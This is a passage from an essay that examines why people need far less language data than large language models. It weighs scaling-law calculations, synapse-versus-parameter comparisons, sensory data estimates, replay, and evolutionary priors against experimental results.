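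Researchers disagree about what causes diffusion models' advantage. Ni and colleagues attribute it to learning in any order, extra computation, and the variety that comes from hiding tokens at random. They found that adding noise to an ordinary model's inputs or parameters helped but didn't close the gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reached a different conclusion by training a hybrid model, which received partly hidden text but still learned to predict the next token. An ordinary model began to overfit after about 10,000 training steps, while the hybrid and the full diffusion model both kept improving, with almost identical results. If that holds generally, most of the benefit comes from hiding tokens, which is another form of regularisation and doesn't require a diffusion model.

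Another way to use computation is to generate more text from the existing training data. Ordinary training considers one document at a time and so misses connections between documents, such as a research article and the code that implements it. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tries to recover these connections. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that the researchers first find pairs of related documents in the training data, then train a model to write one member of each pair when given the other. They then apply this model to the whole collection to produce a large amount of new text.

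The researchers tested the method on a network with 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens, and found that it outperformed alternatives that used the same amount of computation. The synthetic documents went beyond paraphrase. The researchers suggest that the model that writes them has to infer the underlying idea of one document before it can write another about that idea. All the information still comes from the original collection, so the improvement comes from learning more from the same data. A person who works out how two things she has read fit together may benefit similarly, although, as Byrnes says of imagined practice, this takes time away from new experience.

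The method doesn't depend on surplus parameters, however. This network trained on about 300 tokens per parameter, the opposite extreme from the brain. Its success is evidence that computation can make up for missing text, but it isn't evidence about whether extra parameters can.

### The savings compared with the gap

The table compares these results with the human case. For ensembles, the parameter count is the total across all members. A dash means that the result isn't expressed as a single factor.

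| Study | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Parameters per token | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, repetition | up to 8.7 billion | 100 million to 178 billion | over 20 at most | 3.7 with four epochs, 16.4 at the fitted limit |
| Kim and colleagues, one network | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 7 | 2.09, or 2.29 at the fitted limit |
| Kim and colleagues, ensemble of five | 7 billion | 200 million | 35 | 3.75, or 5.17 at the fitted limit |
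| Kim and colleagues, extra training in mathematics | 24 billion | 4 billion | 6 | 17.5 |
| Q Labs, ensemble | 18 billion | 100 million | 180 | 10 |
| Baron and colleagues | up to 398 million per network | 100 million | up to 4 per network | about 6, on the Slowrun's reference curve |
| Ni and colleagues, code | 1.7 billion | 10 billion | 0.17 | — |
| Ni and colleagues, general text | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 | — |
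| *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* | 3 billion | up to 1 trillion, including repeated or synthetic text | at least 0.003 | — |
| Human adult | 100 trillion synapses | 270 million | 370,000 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 to be explained |

The two factors have different baselines, since Muennighoff and colleagues compare repeated text with new text, while Kim and colleagues compare against an ordinary method that already repeats its text. We might therefore multiply the factors, 16.4 and 5.17, to get a reduction of about 85 times in the data needed. This estimate is generous, because both factors are extrapolated limits and the methods may not combine so neatly. It would still leave a factor of between 12 and 12,000 unexplained.

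Multiplying the result again by the tenfold saving that Patel derived for infinite parameters would count the effect of size twice, because Kim and colleagues' figure of 5.17 already assumes infinitely large networks. Gwern's tenfold gain from better training also includes some of this effect, since the studies behind it used networks that were already large for their text.

The additive Chinchilla formula has failed in several cases for networks with many parameters and little text. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, very large networks got worse where the formula predicted improvement. In the newer scaling laws, repeating text does more damage to larger networks. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, where careful tuning removed the damage, extra parameters stopped helping much sooner than the formula predicts. For the trade-off view to hold, extra parameters would have to help more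 than the formula predicts, and no published run shows this on the scale required.

These experiments use close to the amount of text a person encounters, so applying their results to the brain mainly means extrapolating to far more parameters. The brain has about 50,000 times as many synapses per token as Kim and colleagues' largest single network has parameters per token, and about 2,000 times as many as the Slowrun ensemble. None of these experiments could show a change in behaviour somewhere in that range. But if we also count sensory input as data, at 300 billion tokens, the brain has only about 330 synapses per token, less than twice the Slowrun ensemble's ratio.

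## How to count parameters and data in a brain

The brain has about 370,000 synapses for every token of language an adult has encountered. If sights and sounds also count as data, the ratio could be a few hundred, or even less than one. These ratios depend on treating a synapse as a parameter and on choosing a unit for experience. Both choices are debatable, but the unit for experience affects the ratio far more.

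### Counting synapses

Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from about 100 trillion, the figure Patel uses, to 1,000 trillion. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculated how much storage a complete map of them would take, and had to allow for wide variation in the published counts. People often estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, but nobody knows that average precisely. About 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, but most of those are tiny cells with about five inputs each, and the cerebellum probably has no more than 2 trillion synapses. The 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex have perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 16 to 160 trillion in total.

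This uncertainty hardly changes the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts, because nearly all of the brain's reducible loss comes from the shortage of text. Even if 10,000 synapses did the work of one parameter, the predicted loss would rise only from 3.49 to 3.64. The brain would then count as a network of 10 billion parameters, still more than 700 times as many as the compute-optimal rule recommends for so little text.

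How many parameters a synapse is worth matters more when we compare the brain with current models. If a synapse is worth a twentieth of a parameter, the brain is no larger than a frontier model, which has 5 trillion parameters according to Patel, and the brain's size can't explain why it needs less data.

### What a synapse can store

One way to convert synapses into parameters is to compare how much information each can hold. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscope images of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory, to estimate this for synapses. They looked for places where one nerve fibre makes two or more contacts with the same branch of another cell. These synapses have had the same signals on both sides, so they ought to be equally strong, and any difference between them is a measure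 of noise. Larger synapses are stronger, so the researchers compared sizes. The paired synapses were so similar that about 26 distinguishable sizes would fit within the full range, which corresponds to log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits per synapse. Members of the same group later measured only 2.7 bits in the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring area.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information parameters can store by training transformers on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict it by memorising it. For example, 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 contain 704 bits of information. If a trained model's predictions can compress that sequence to 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. The researchers increased the amount of random text until the total stored stopped rising.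 The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for those with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added little.

Other experiments give lower figures. Song and Ye measured 0.78 bits per parameter in small transformers that memorised random answers to arithmetic-style problems. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of parameters that developers add to a trained model and train separately. That number may be too low, because the largest dataset gave the highest result and training was short. Depending on which measurements we compare, a synapse stores between 0.7 and 6 times as much as a parameter.

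The agreement means less than it seems to, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes between the information an ideal observer could read directly from a synapse and the information a network can store and then retrieve through the firing of its neurons. Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits per synapse is a measure of what an observer could read, while Morris and colleagues' 3.51 bits per parameter is a measure of what a model can retrieve. Reading a 16-bit parameter directly would yield 16 bits, so the model retrieves less than a quarter of what an observer could read. If brains retrieved the same share, a synapse would provide about 1 bit, and matching one parameter would take three or four synapses.

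A synapse's location can also hold information. Brains grow new connections and remove old ones, and selecting one of 1,000 possible target cells would add another 10 bits. Again, this is the most an observer could read, and the brain may use much less.

The Chinchilla formula relates the number of parameters to loss, not to storage capacity, and two networks that can memorise equally long random sequences could differ in how well they learn English. The storage measurements make an exchange rate near one plausible, but they don't establish it.

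### Complicated neurons and shared parameters

Counting each synapse as one parameter could greatly understate how many parameters the brain has, because a single neuron may be equivalent to a whole deep network. Beniaguev and colleagues reported in 2021 that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate one pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex. An artificial neuron, by contrast, just adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum.

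There are two reasons not to draw that conclusion. First, the network imitated a detailed computer simulation of a neuron, down to the timing of individual spikes, and much of that detail may have no role in what the brain computes. Similarly, engineers use models with 22 parameters to describe a transistor's physical behavior, though in a digital circuit all that matters is whether the transistor is on or off. Second, the researchers did not test the reverse case. It might take many biological neurons to imitate one artificial neuron precisely, in which case each kind would look complicated when measured in units of the other.

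More importantly, N in the formula counts numbers that training can adjust, whereas the parameters of the imitating network describe the shape and chemistry of a type of cell, which stay roughly the same while the animal learns. Neurons do have adjustable properties besides their synapses, such as how much input they need before they fire, but even five of these per neuron would add at most 0.5% to a count of 1,000 or more synapses. A complicated neuron might make better use of its synapses, which would mean a smaller A for brains, but it wouldn't have many more parameters.

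Artificial networks save parameters through weight sharing, which means using the same parameters in many places. An image network might detect edges with a filter of nine parameters and apply it at a million positions in a picture. The visual cortex can't copy its synapses from place to place, so it would need 9 million of them to do the same job. Counting synapses therefore overstates the brain's effective number of parameters. Knoche expects the correction to be small, because the early visual areas, where most of this duplication occurs, have only a few percent of the brain's synapses.

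Weight sharing also affects how much data a learner needs. A shared filter learns from every part of every picture, while each separate copy in a brain learns only from what falls on its own patch of the retina. Without sharing, a brain has a harder learning problem, unless its early wiring or eye movements make up for it. The difference is smaller for language, because a transformer applies the same parameters to every token in a passage and the brain also uses the same synapses for one word after another.

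### The part of the brain that handles language

Most of the brain's synapses are used for things other than language. Anatomists divide the cortex into about 50 areas, and the two classical language regions, Broca's and Wernicke's areas, cover about three of them. If all the areas were the same size, these three would make up 6% of the cortex and contain about a billion neurons and 1 to 10 trillion synapses. By this count, the human language system has about as many synapses as DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3 has parameters, so it doesn't have many extra synapses to make up for having less data.

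This would be a serious problem for the trade-off view if people used only the language regions to understand language. But understanding a sentence often takes knowledge from elsewhere in the brain. For example, a reader has to know how objects fit inside each other to work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy won't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A language model must store that kind of knowledge in the same parameters that handle its grammar. So its parameter count should be compared with a number of synapses somewhere between that of the language regions and that of the whole brain, but we don't know what that number is.

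The auditory cortex takes up about 7% of the cortex, so it probably has more than a trillion synapses. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech about as accurately as people do in many conditions, with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. This suggests synapses are worth much less than parameters for this task. But the auditory cortex also locates sounds, recognises voices and follows music, and Whisper was trained on far more speech than anyone hears in a lifetime, with transcripts. The trade-off view would predict that a small network trained on a lot of data could match a large one trained on little.

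### Total and active parameters

Many large models are sparse. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters on any one token. The total number of parameters limits how much the model can store, while the active number determines how much computation each token takes.

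The brain is also sparse, meaning that most neurons are silent at any given moment. One online commenter therefore compared it to a sparse model with 250 trillion parameters, of which one in 32, or about 8 trillion, would be active, and estimated how much text that model would need. Meta's experiments with Llama 3, a model that uses all its parameters on every token, suggested about 40 tokens per parameter. The commenter multiplied this by six for the sparse design, and by 1.5 because the best ratio seemed to rise with computation, to get roughly 350 tokens per active parameter. The model would then need about 2,700 trillion tokens, ten million times what an adult has encountered.

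The commenter noted that there isn't nearly enough natural text to do this, and argued that because people who are blind from birth still become intelligent, the brain must be able to generate a lot of training data from a little experience. But 2,700 trillion is a compute-optimal figure, and a model trained on less would still learn something. On the trade-off view, the brain is far from that optimum and doesn't need to be near it. The estimate also combines adjustments from two separate studies and extrapolates both to a model far larger than any trained in either study.

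The analogy between the two kinds of sparsity is also loose. A mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts separately for each token, while a person takes perhaps a third of a second to hear a word, and different neurons fire at different moments during that time.

### How much a child sees

Counting sensory input as data could change the comparison far more than any correction to the synapse count. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much data a four-year-old has received through the eyes. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total. He assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, which gives about 1.15 petabytes. Ten trillion tokens of text, at 2 bytes each, occupy 20 terabytes, so the child would have received about 57 times as much data. At the same rate, a twelve-year-old would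 have received about 170 times as much.

In an appendix to his essay, Knoche corrects several of these numbers. Measurements of the guinea pig retina suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so Knoche counts them as 1.2 eyes, which gives about 12 million bits a second. Over some 200 million waking seconds to the age of 12, the total is about 2,400 trillion bits. Because training collections have grown, he compares this with 40 trillion tokens, which contain 160 trillion bits at 4 bits of information per token. The child has received 15 times as much.

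That factor of 15 depends on treating text and vision differently. Four bits is roughly the information in a token that the preceding text doesn't predict. If we instead count the 16 bits a token takes up in storage, the child's advantage in data falls to a factor of four. The retina also removes some redundancy from what it sends, but the visual count still includes everything that repeats over longer periods, as Knoche acknowledges. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall every morning for years receives billions of bits and learns very little from most of them.

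Another way to count data is in pictures. In a discussion of *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big*, a commenter asked whether there was any principled reason not to double or halve the number of snapshots per second, and there isn't an obvious one. If an image model turned each picture into 250 tokens, the same childhood would come to 50 billion tokens by the age of 12 at one picture a second, or 500 billion at ten a second. Patel's estimate in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, is in this range. Knoche's retinal total, converted at 4 bits per token, is 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times more.

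A much lower estimate comes from how fast people act on what they sense. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, but that human behaviour expresses only about 10. For example, a skilled typist types 120 words a minute, which is ten letters a second at five letters a word. English carries about 1 bit per letter, so she produces about 10 bits a second. If people learned at the same rate, 200 million waking seconds would supply 2 billion bits, equivalent to 500 million tokens, which is close to the amount of language a person encounters.

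But people can learn faster than their behaviour shows. A child who watches a busy street for a minute might say only one word about it, yet she may have learned something about how cars move, how people avoid each other and what shadows look like. Ten bits a second is a measure of how fast people can express choices, and it probably understates how fast they learn.

At the measured 4.7 bits per synapse, a brain with 100 trillion synapses could store 470 trillion bits. The 270 million tokens of language contain about 1 billion bits, so they would fit more than 400,000 times over. The retina's output by the age of 12 would fill that capacity five times. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise until they run out of capacity, and only then start to replace memorised details with general patterns. If brains do the same and most visual input is new information,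 the brain doesn't have the spare capacity that the trade-off view requires. The input would just about fit if four fifths of it were redundant and only the rest had to be stored.

### The formula with sensory data included

The table shows what the 2022 formula predicts for a brain with 100 trillion synapses under five ways of counting its data. The last two columns describe the compute-optimal network that would reach the same loss.

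| What counts as data | Tokens | Predicted loss | Parameters of the matching network | Training tokens of the matching network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language up to adulthood | 270 million | 3.49 | 87 million | 2.3 billion |
| Ten bits a second to age 12 | 500 million | 3.20 | 140 million | 4.2 billion |
| Sensory input, low estimate | 10 billion | 2.35 | 1.7 billion | 82 billion |
| Sensory input, higher estimate | 100 billion | 2.04 | 11 billion | 790 billion |
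| All retinal output to age 12 | 600 trillion | 1.73 | 8 trillion | 2,400 trillion |

A calculation for 10 billion tokens shows where the third row comes from. The data term is 410.7/(10^10)^0.28, or 0.651, and the size term for 100 trillion synapses is 0.007, so the reducible loss is 0.658. At the compute-optimal split, the size term makes up 45% of the reducible loss, so the matching network has a size term of 0.297. Solving 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.297 gives about 1.7 billion parameters. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted give somewhat larger networks, with 3.2 billion parameters for 10 billion tokens and 34 billion for 100 billion.

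So tens of billions of sensory tokens would greatly reduce the loss the formula gives for a brain, but not to the level of a current frontier model. To match the formula's loss for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a brain would need about 12 trillion tokens. That is at least a hundred times the table's sensory estimates, but only a fiftieth of the retinal total. If we accept the retinal total, people have no advantage in data efficiency to explain. The brain would also have 6 tokens per synapse, not far below the rule of thumb of 20 per parameter, so it would hardly be over-parameterised.

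We shouldn't take that last row very seriously, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to text. Their experiments don't show that we could replace a trillion tokens of a network's training text with a trillion tokens of video and have it predict sentences equally well. The formula's exponents are probably different for video, too. Byrnes adds that if we count what people see, we should also count the pictures used to train models, which would shift the comparison back the other way.

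### Blindness and deafness

People blind from birth provide a test of whether visual data matter this much. Byrnes roughly estimates that sight accounts for more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. If every bit of sensory data were as useful as text, someone blind from birth would have at most about 6 trillion tokens instead of 600 trillion. The formula would then match a blind person to a compute-optimal network of about 280 billion parameters, and a sighted person to one of 8 trillion.

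Patel and Byrnes see no such difference, except in tasks that directly need the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and that this is still enough. Neither cites a study. Gwern says deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He still concludes that the volume of sensory input can't be critical.

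Gwern's qualification suggests that the amount of language matters even if the amount of sensation doesn't. Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and may go for years with little access to any language. If they later struggle with language, that is what we would expect from a shortage of data. Patel's claim about signing is also uncertain, because fluent signers can convey ideas about as quickly as speakers. Deaf children in signing families may therefore not be short of language, though they overhear fewer conversations among strangers.

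The argument from blindness shows that people can do without sight, but not that sighted people learn nothing from it. A blind child can learn the shape of a cup by touch and the layout of a room by walking around it. She also hears sighted people describe what they see, just as a text-only model reads their descriptions. If people learn much the same facts about the world through each sense, losing one removes a huge number of bits but very little knowledge. People who can neither see nor hear are a stronger test because they rely mainly on touch. But they are few, and some of the most accomplished had normal senses at first. Helen Keller, for example, could see and hear until she lost both at 19 months.

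Redundancy is the best explanation for these cases, and it counts heavily against the retinal total. But blind people still have touch, movement and hearing, which could supply the equivalent of billions of tokens. The argument is therefore much stronger against the last row of the table than against the two rows above it.

### Replayed memories

The brain also replays old experience. When a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire in a certain order, and they fire in the same order again during rest and sleep, up to about 20 times faster. If each replay counted as new data, the human total would be much larger than a count of words and sights alone.

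Byrnes objects that someone who is replaying a memory isn't taking in anything new. This applies to daydreaming but is a weaker objection for sleep, when people aren't gathering data anyway. If a person replayed the day's experience at 20 times normal speed through eight hours of sleep, they would get through 160 hours of experience, or ten repetitions of a 16-hour day. Real replay comes in short bursts, so ten is an overestimate.

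Ten repetitions are worth less than ten new days, however. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, one pass followed by ten repetitions counts as about 8.4 passes of new text. Sleep could therefore raise an adult's 270 million tokens to the equivalent of about 2.3 billion. This increase matters, but it is small compared with a 120,000-fold gap. The brain might get more from replay than a language model gets from rereading, for example by recombining memories into situations that never happened, but that advantage would come from how the brain uses its experience.

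It is therefore better to count replay as computation than as data. The puzzle is how people learn so much from so little contact with the world, and replay adds no contact. Replay is one possible answer, just as training for several epochs is one way to get more from a small collection of text. If D includes only new experience, effective replay appears in the formula as a smaller B.

### Changing the units

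Some claims about the brain depend entirely on what we call one piece of data. A commenter on an earlier discussion of scaling laws pointed out that a "data point" could be one token or, equally well, everything a model processes in one pass, which might be 1,000 tokens. If we measure D in passages of 1,000 tokens, every value of D becomes 1,000 times smaller. The formula gives the same losses if we also divide B by 1,000^0.28, which is about 7. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter becomes one passage for every 50 parameters, so the same networks now appear to have many more parameters than data.

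So having more synapses than data points doesn't by itself make a brain over-parameterised. Hinton counted each second of life as one piece of data, which gave him 100,000 synapses per piece. If we count bits from the retina instead, a twelve-year-old has received 24 bits for every synapse. We also can't conclude that a brain is over-parameterised from its 370,000 synapses per token. That ratio is striking only because artificial networks do best with about 20 tokens per parameter, and the comparison assumes that a token is an equivalent unit of data for a brain and a transformer.

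Other results don't depend on the unit. The exponents α and β stay the same, and so does the 8.5-fold limit on how far infinitely many parameters could reduce the text needed, since its formula contains neither A nor B. The ratio between two learners' data also stays the same as long as we measure both in the same way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 120,000 times as much language as an adult encounters, whether we count it in tokens, words or pages.

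The coefficients A and B do change with the units, which makes part of the disagreement between the two views hard to define. Saying that a synapse is worth a tenth of a parameter is equivalent to saying that a brain's A is about 2.2 times larger. Similarly, suppose each word a person hears comes with enough sights, sounds and social cues to make it as useful as 120,000 tokens of plain text. If we count only the words, the person's B is 26 times smaller than a language model's, as the different-curve view requires. If we also count the sights, sounds and social cues, the person has the same B as the model and far more data than the word count suggests. Both descriptions predict the same loss, but the first attributes the person's efficiency to the learner and the second attributes it to the experience.

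A larger β can't come from a choice of units. If children's advantage over language models grew steadily as they encountered more language, no fixed exchange rate between words and tokens could explain it. The rate would have to rise as they got older, with each word bringing more useful experience at fifteen than at five.

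## How much of human data efficiency comes from evolution

All the counts of human data so far begin at birth. A language model starts with random parameters, but a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. If evolution did much of the learning, counting from birth leaves out most of the data that shaped a person, and people's better learning curve is partly inherited.

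Amodei holds a version of this view. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told Patel that pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, lies between human evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. He said language models start as blank slates, while people get many of their priors from evolution and are born with brain regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He considered the difference in how much data models and people need a puzzle, as he had in 2023.

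### What fits in a genome

Arithmetic supports Patel's objection that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. The genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives 3 gigabytes, the size of a text file that uses one byte per letter.) At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes, over 2,000 times as much as the genome. The brain has 17,000 synapses for every bit in the genome.

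The usable part of the genome is smaller still. Patel notes that only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, but comparisons between species suggest that selection preserves only about a tenth of the genome. That tenth also includes the instructions for the rest of the body, such as the liver and the immune system.

The genome's size alone doesn't rule out that it contains a trained network, because useful networks can be much smaller than a frontier model. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote fairly fluent paragraphs. At 4 bits per parameter, it would fit in 750 megabytes. A stronger reason for doubt is that genes can make one type of cell grow towards another but have no known way to set the strengths of individual synapses.

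Evolution's data is also hard to count in tokens. Suppose people have been talking for 300,000 years, with a new generation every 25 years. A single line of descent then includes 12,000 ancestors, who together heard about 3 trillion tokens, a tenth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text. But selection depended only on how many of their children survived, so hardly any of what they heard could have reached the genome.

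Newborns provide another reason to think that evolution did not supply the missing text. Suppose people inherit the equivalent of D₀ tokens, so that their data term is B/(D + D₀)^β. With the 2022 constants, an adult would match DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data term if D₀ were about 32 trillion. The 270 million tokens of a childhood would then add less than 0.001% to the total, so a newborn would predict speech as well as an adult. But real newborns know no words, and they can learn whichever language they hear. Evolution must therefore help mostly by making people learn language faster, which means a smaller B or a larger β in the formula.

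### How a short prior can save a lot of data

A prior can be very short and still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose an animal has to find out which of a million yes-or-no features of its surroundings signals danger. A learner that fits a separate weight to every feature needs about a million examples, because fewer examples don't determine the weights. If the learner instead assumes that only one feature matters, it can discard any feature that mispredicts danger even once. If the features vary at random, each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong features, so after 24 examples the chance that any wrong feature remains is about 6%.

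The assumption takes one sentence to state and cuts the data needed by a factor of about 40,000. But it would be disastrous if danger depended on two features together, because the learner would discard both. A prior reduces the data needed only if it fits the world, and natural selection is a way of finding priors that fit.

Genes could reduce the data the brain needs by building assumptions into its architecture. Weight sharing, which greatly reduces the data image networks need, takes only a line of code to specify. The brain can't share weights between synapses, but its early wiring could still make some patterns easier to learn than others. Genes can also influence the learning rule, for example by setting how readily synapses change in each brain area at different ages.

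Another possibility is that evolution found good reward functions, which determine what a learner tries to achieve. A language model in pretraining has only one goal, while animals have many, including food, warmth, company and the avoidance of pain. According to Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers these goals a more significant find than good settings for learning. (Byrnes gives more of the credit to the brain's learning algorithm.)

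Infants' interest in faces shows how a simple goal could save data. Newborns tend to turn towards anything that looks roughly like two eyes above a mouth. Such a crude detector needs little genetic information, but it makes a baby spend many hours looking at faces, which the baby can use to learn to tell them apart.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, found that an extra goal could make a large difference to an artificial learner too. In a small game that gave no reward until the end, a standard learning program wasn't close to finishing after 10 million steps. A program that was also rewarded for curiosity, by seeking out situations it couldn't yet predict, finished after about 4 million. The standard program would have needed at least 2.5 times as many steps, and probably far more, since it had made so little progress.

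### Taking familiar cues away from people

Dubey and colleagues' main experiment tested how much people rely on what they already know. They designed a larger game in which a figure has to climb platforms and ladders, pick up a key and reach a door, while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They didn't tell players the goal. They then changed how the game looked, or how the ladders worked, but kept the layout and the shortest route to the door the same. They recruited 120 new players for each version.

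| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder took an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders became plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hid where a player could stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the background textures, but no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
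| Objects became plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues disappeared together | 20 | 40 |

In the hardest version, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the slowest players were most likely to quit, 20 minutes is an underestimate.

Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered games were simply harder to see by making similar changes to the small game and giving it to the curious program, which had no knowledge of keys or monsters to lose. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the program, but it took nearly twice as many steps in the version where things that behave alike no longer looked alike. Weight sharing gives the program's image network a built-in assumption that similar-looking things are similar.

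Prior knowledge therefore made people about 11 times faster at the larger game. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program needed about 4 million, or about 1,300 times as many. If hiding all the cues also slowed people by a factor of 11 in that game, they would need about 33,000 key presses, and the program would still need about 120 times as many.

Some of that remaining advantage must also come from prior knowledge. Even in the hardest version, players knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left, and that games have goals. In the original game, turning gravity sideways raised the average time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. The researchers also made a version with no visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys. They found it extremely hard to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

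In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues gave a program human-like concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals before it played Atari-style games. It learned the games after about as much play as people need. The program wasn't a neural network, and its designers chose concepts that suit such games. But the result shows that a machine with the right prior can match people's data efficiency on at least one kind of task.

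Neither experiment separates what evolution supplies from what people learn in childhood. People must learn some things, such as that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants of two months already seem to expect an object to move as a connected whole. Infants begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This order roughly matches how much worse players did when each kind of cue was removed, so the most useful assumptions also seem to be the earliest. We would expect this if evolution supplied them, but infants already have a lot of visual experience by two months, and with so few items the orders could match by chance.

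Priors also hurt human players in another small game, where the researchers hid rewards in empty space and put a princess in plain view. The 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Giving a network a prior

If short priors save data, researchers should be able to put one into an artificial network and measure the saving. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried this with language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They started with a model by Yang and Piantadosi that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. This Bayesian model gives every possible rule a probability in advance, higher for simpler rules, and updates these probabilities as examples arrive.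 It can learn many such languages from ten or fewer examples, but it is far too slow to learn English.

McCoy and Griffiths used the Bayesian model's prior to generate thousands of formal languages. In each round, a copy of a neural network practised one of them, and the researchers adjusted the original network's starting parameters so that the next copy would learn faster. They then tested the network on 56 languages it hadn't practised. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many.

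The benefit almost disappeared on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, and measured their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The prepared network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. With half the text, they scored 22.7 and 23.4. Doubling the text therefore lowered the ordinary network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. Judged against that improvement, the prior helped as much as about 13% more text when the networks had half the collection, and less than 2% more when they had all of it.

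The prior may have been a poor fit for English. The formal languages used at most ten symbols, while the parents used about 17,000 different words. English does resemble the formal languages in having nested phrases, and the prepared network handled deeply nested ones better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

Even the tenfold saving on formal languages has been disputed. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that the test covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language, many of which had appeared in training. Well and colleagues tried longer strings from a language in which each string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network stopped in the right place for strings with up to 38 As, but too early for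 longer ones. A hundred times more training data raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian model had learned the actual rule, which works at any length. The network also got worse at unseen strings with longer training, so Well and colleagues conclude that it had a favourable starting point and a short training schedule, not a real prior for simple rules.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, examined what the starting point contains and found that practice on a single formal language could help as much as practice on 5,000, if the language required a useful mechanism such as counting. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't easily count. The simplicity of the languages mattered little, since practice on more complicated ones worked just as well. These results make it easier to see how evolution could have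 helped, because a genome can more easily encode a few basic mechanisms than a ranking of all possible grammars.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested a general-purpose prior on larger models. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at the same time, each following a rule based on the state of its neighbours. They used grids of 144 cells with ten possible states, and generated every sequence with a different, randomly chosen rule. To predict how a grid will change, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier steps. The grids contain no words or facts about the world.

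The researchers trained transformers on 164 million tokens of these grids, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The models had 400 million to 3 billion parameters, and the largest was then trained on 98 billion tokens of text. The models needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, including the grid tokens, to reach an ordinary model's final loss, and they ended with 4 to 6% lower perplexity. Starting with grids worked better than starting with ten times as many tokens of ordinary text. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate each token to earlier ones.

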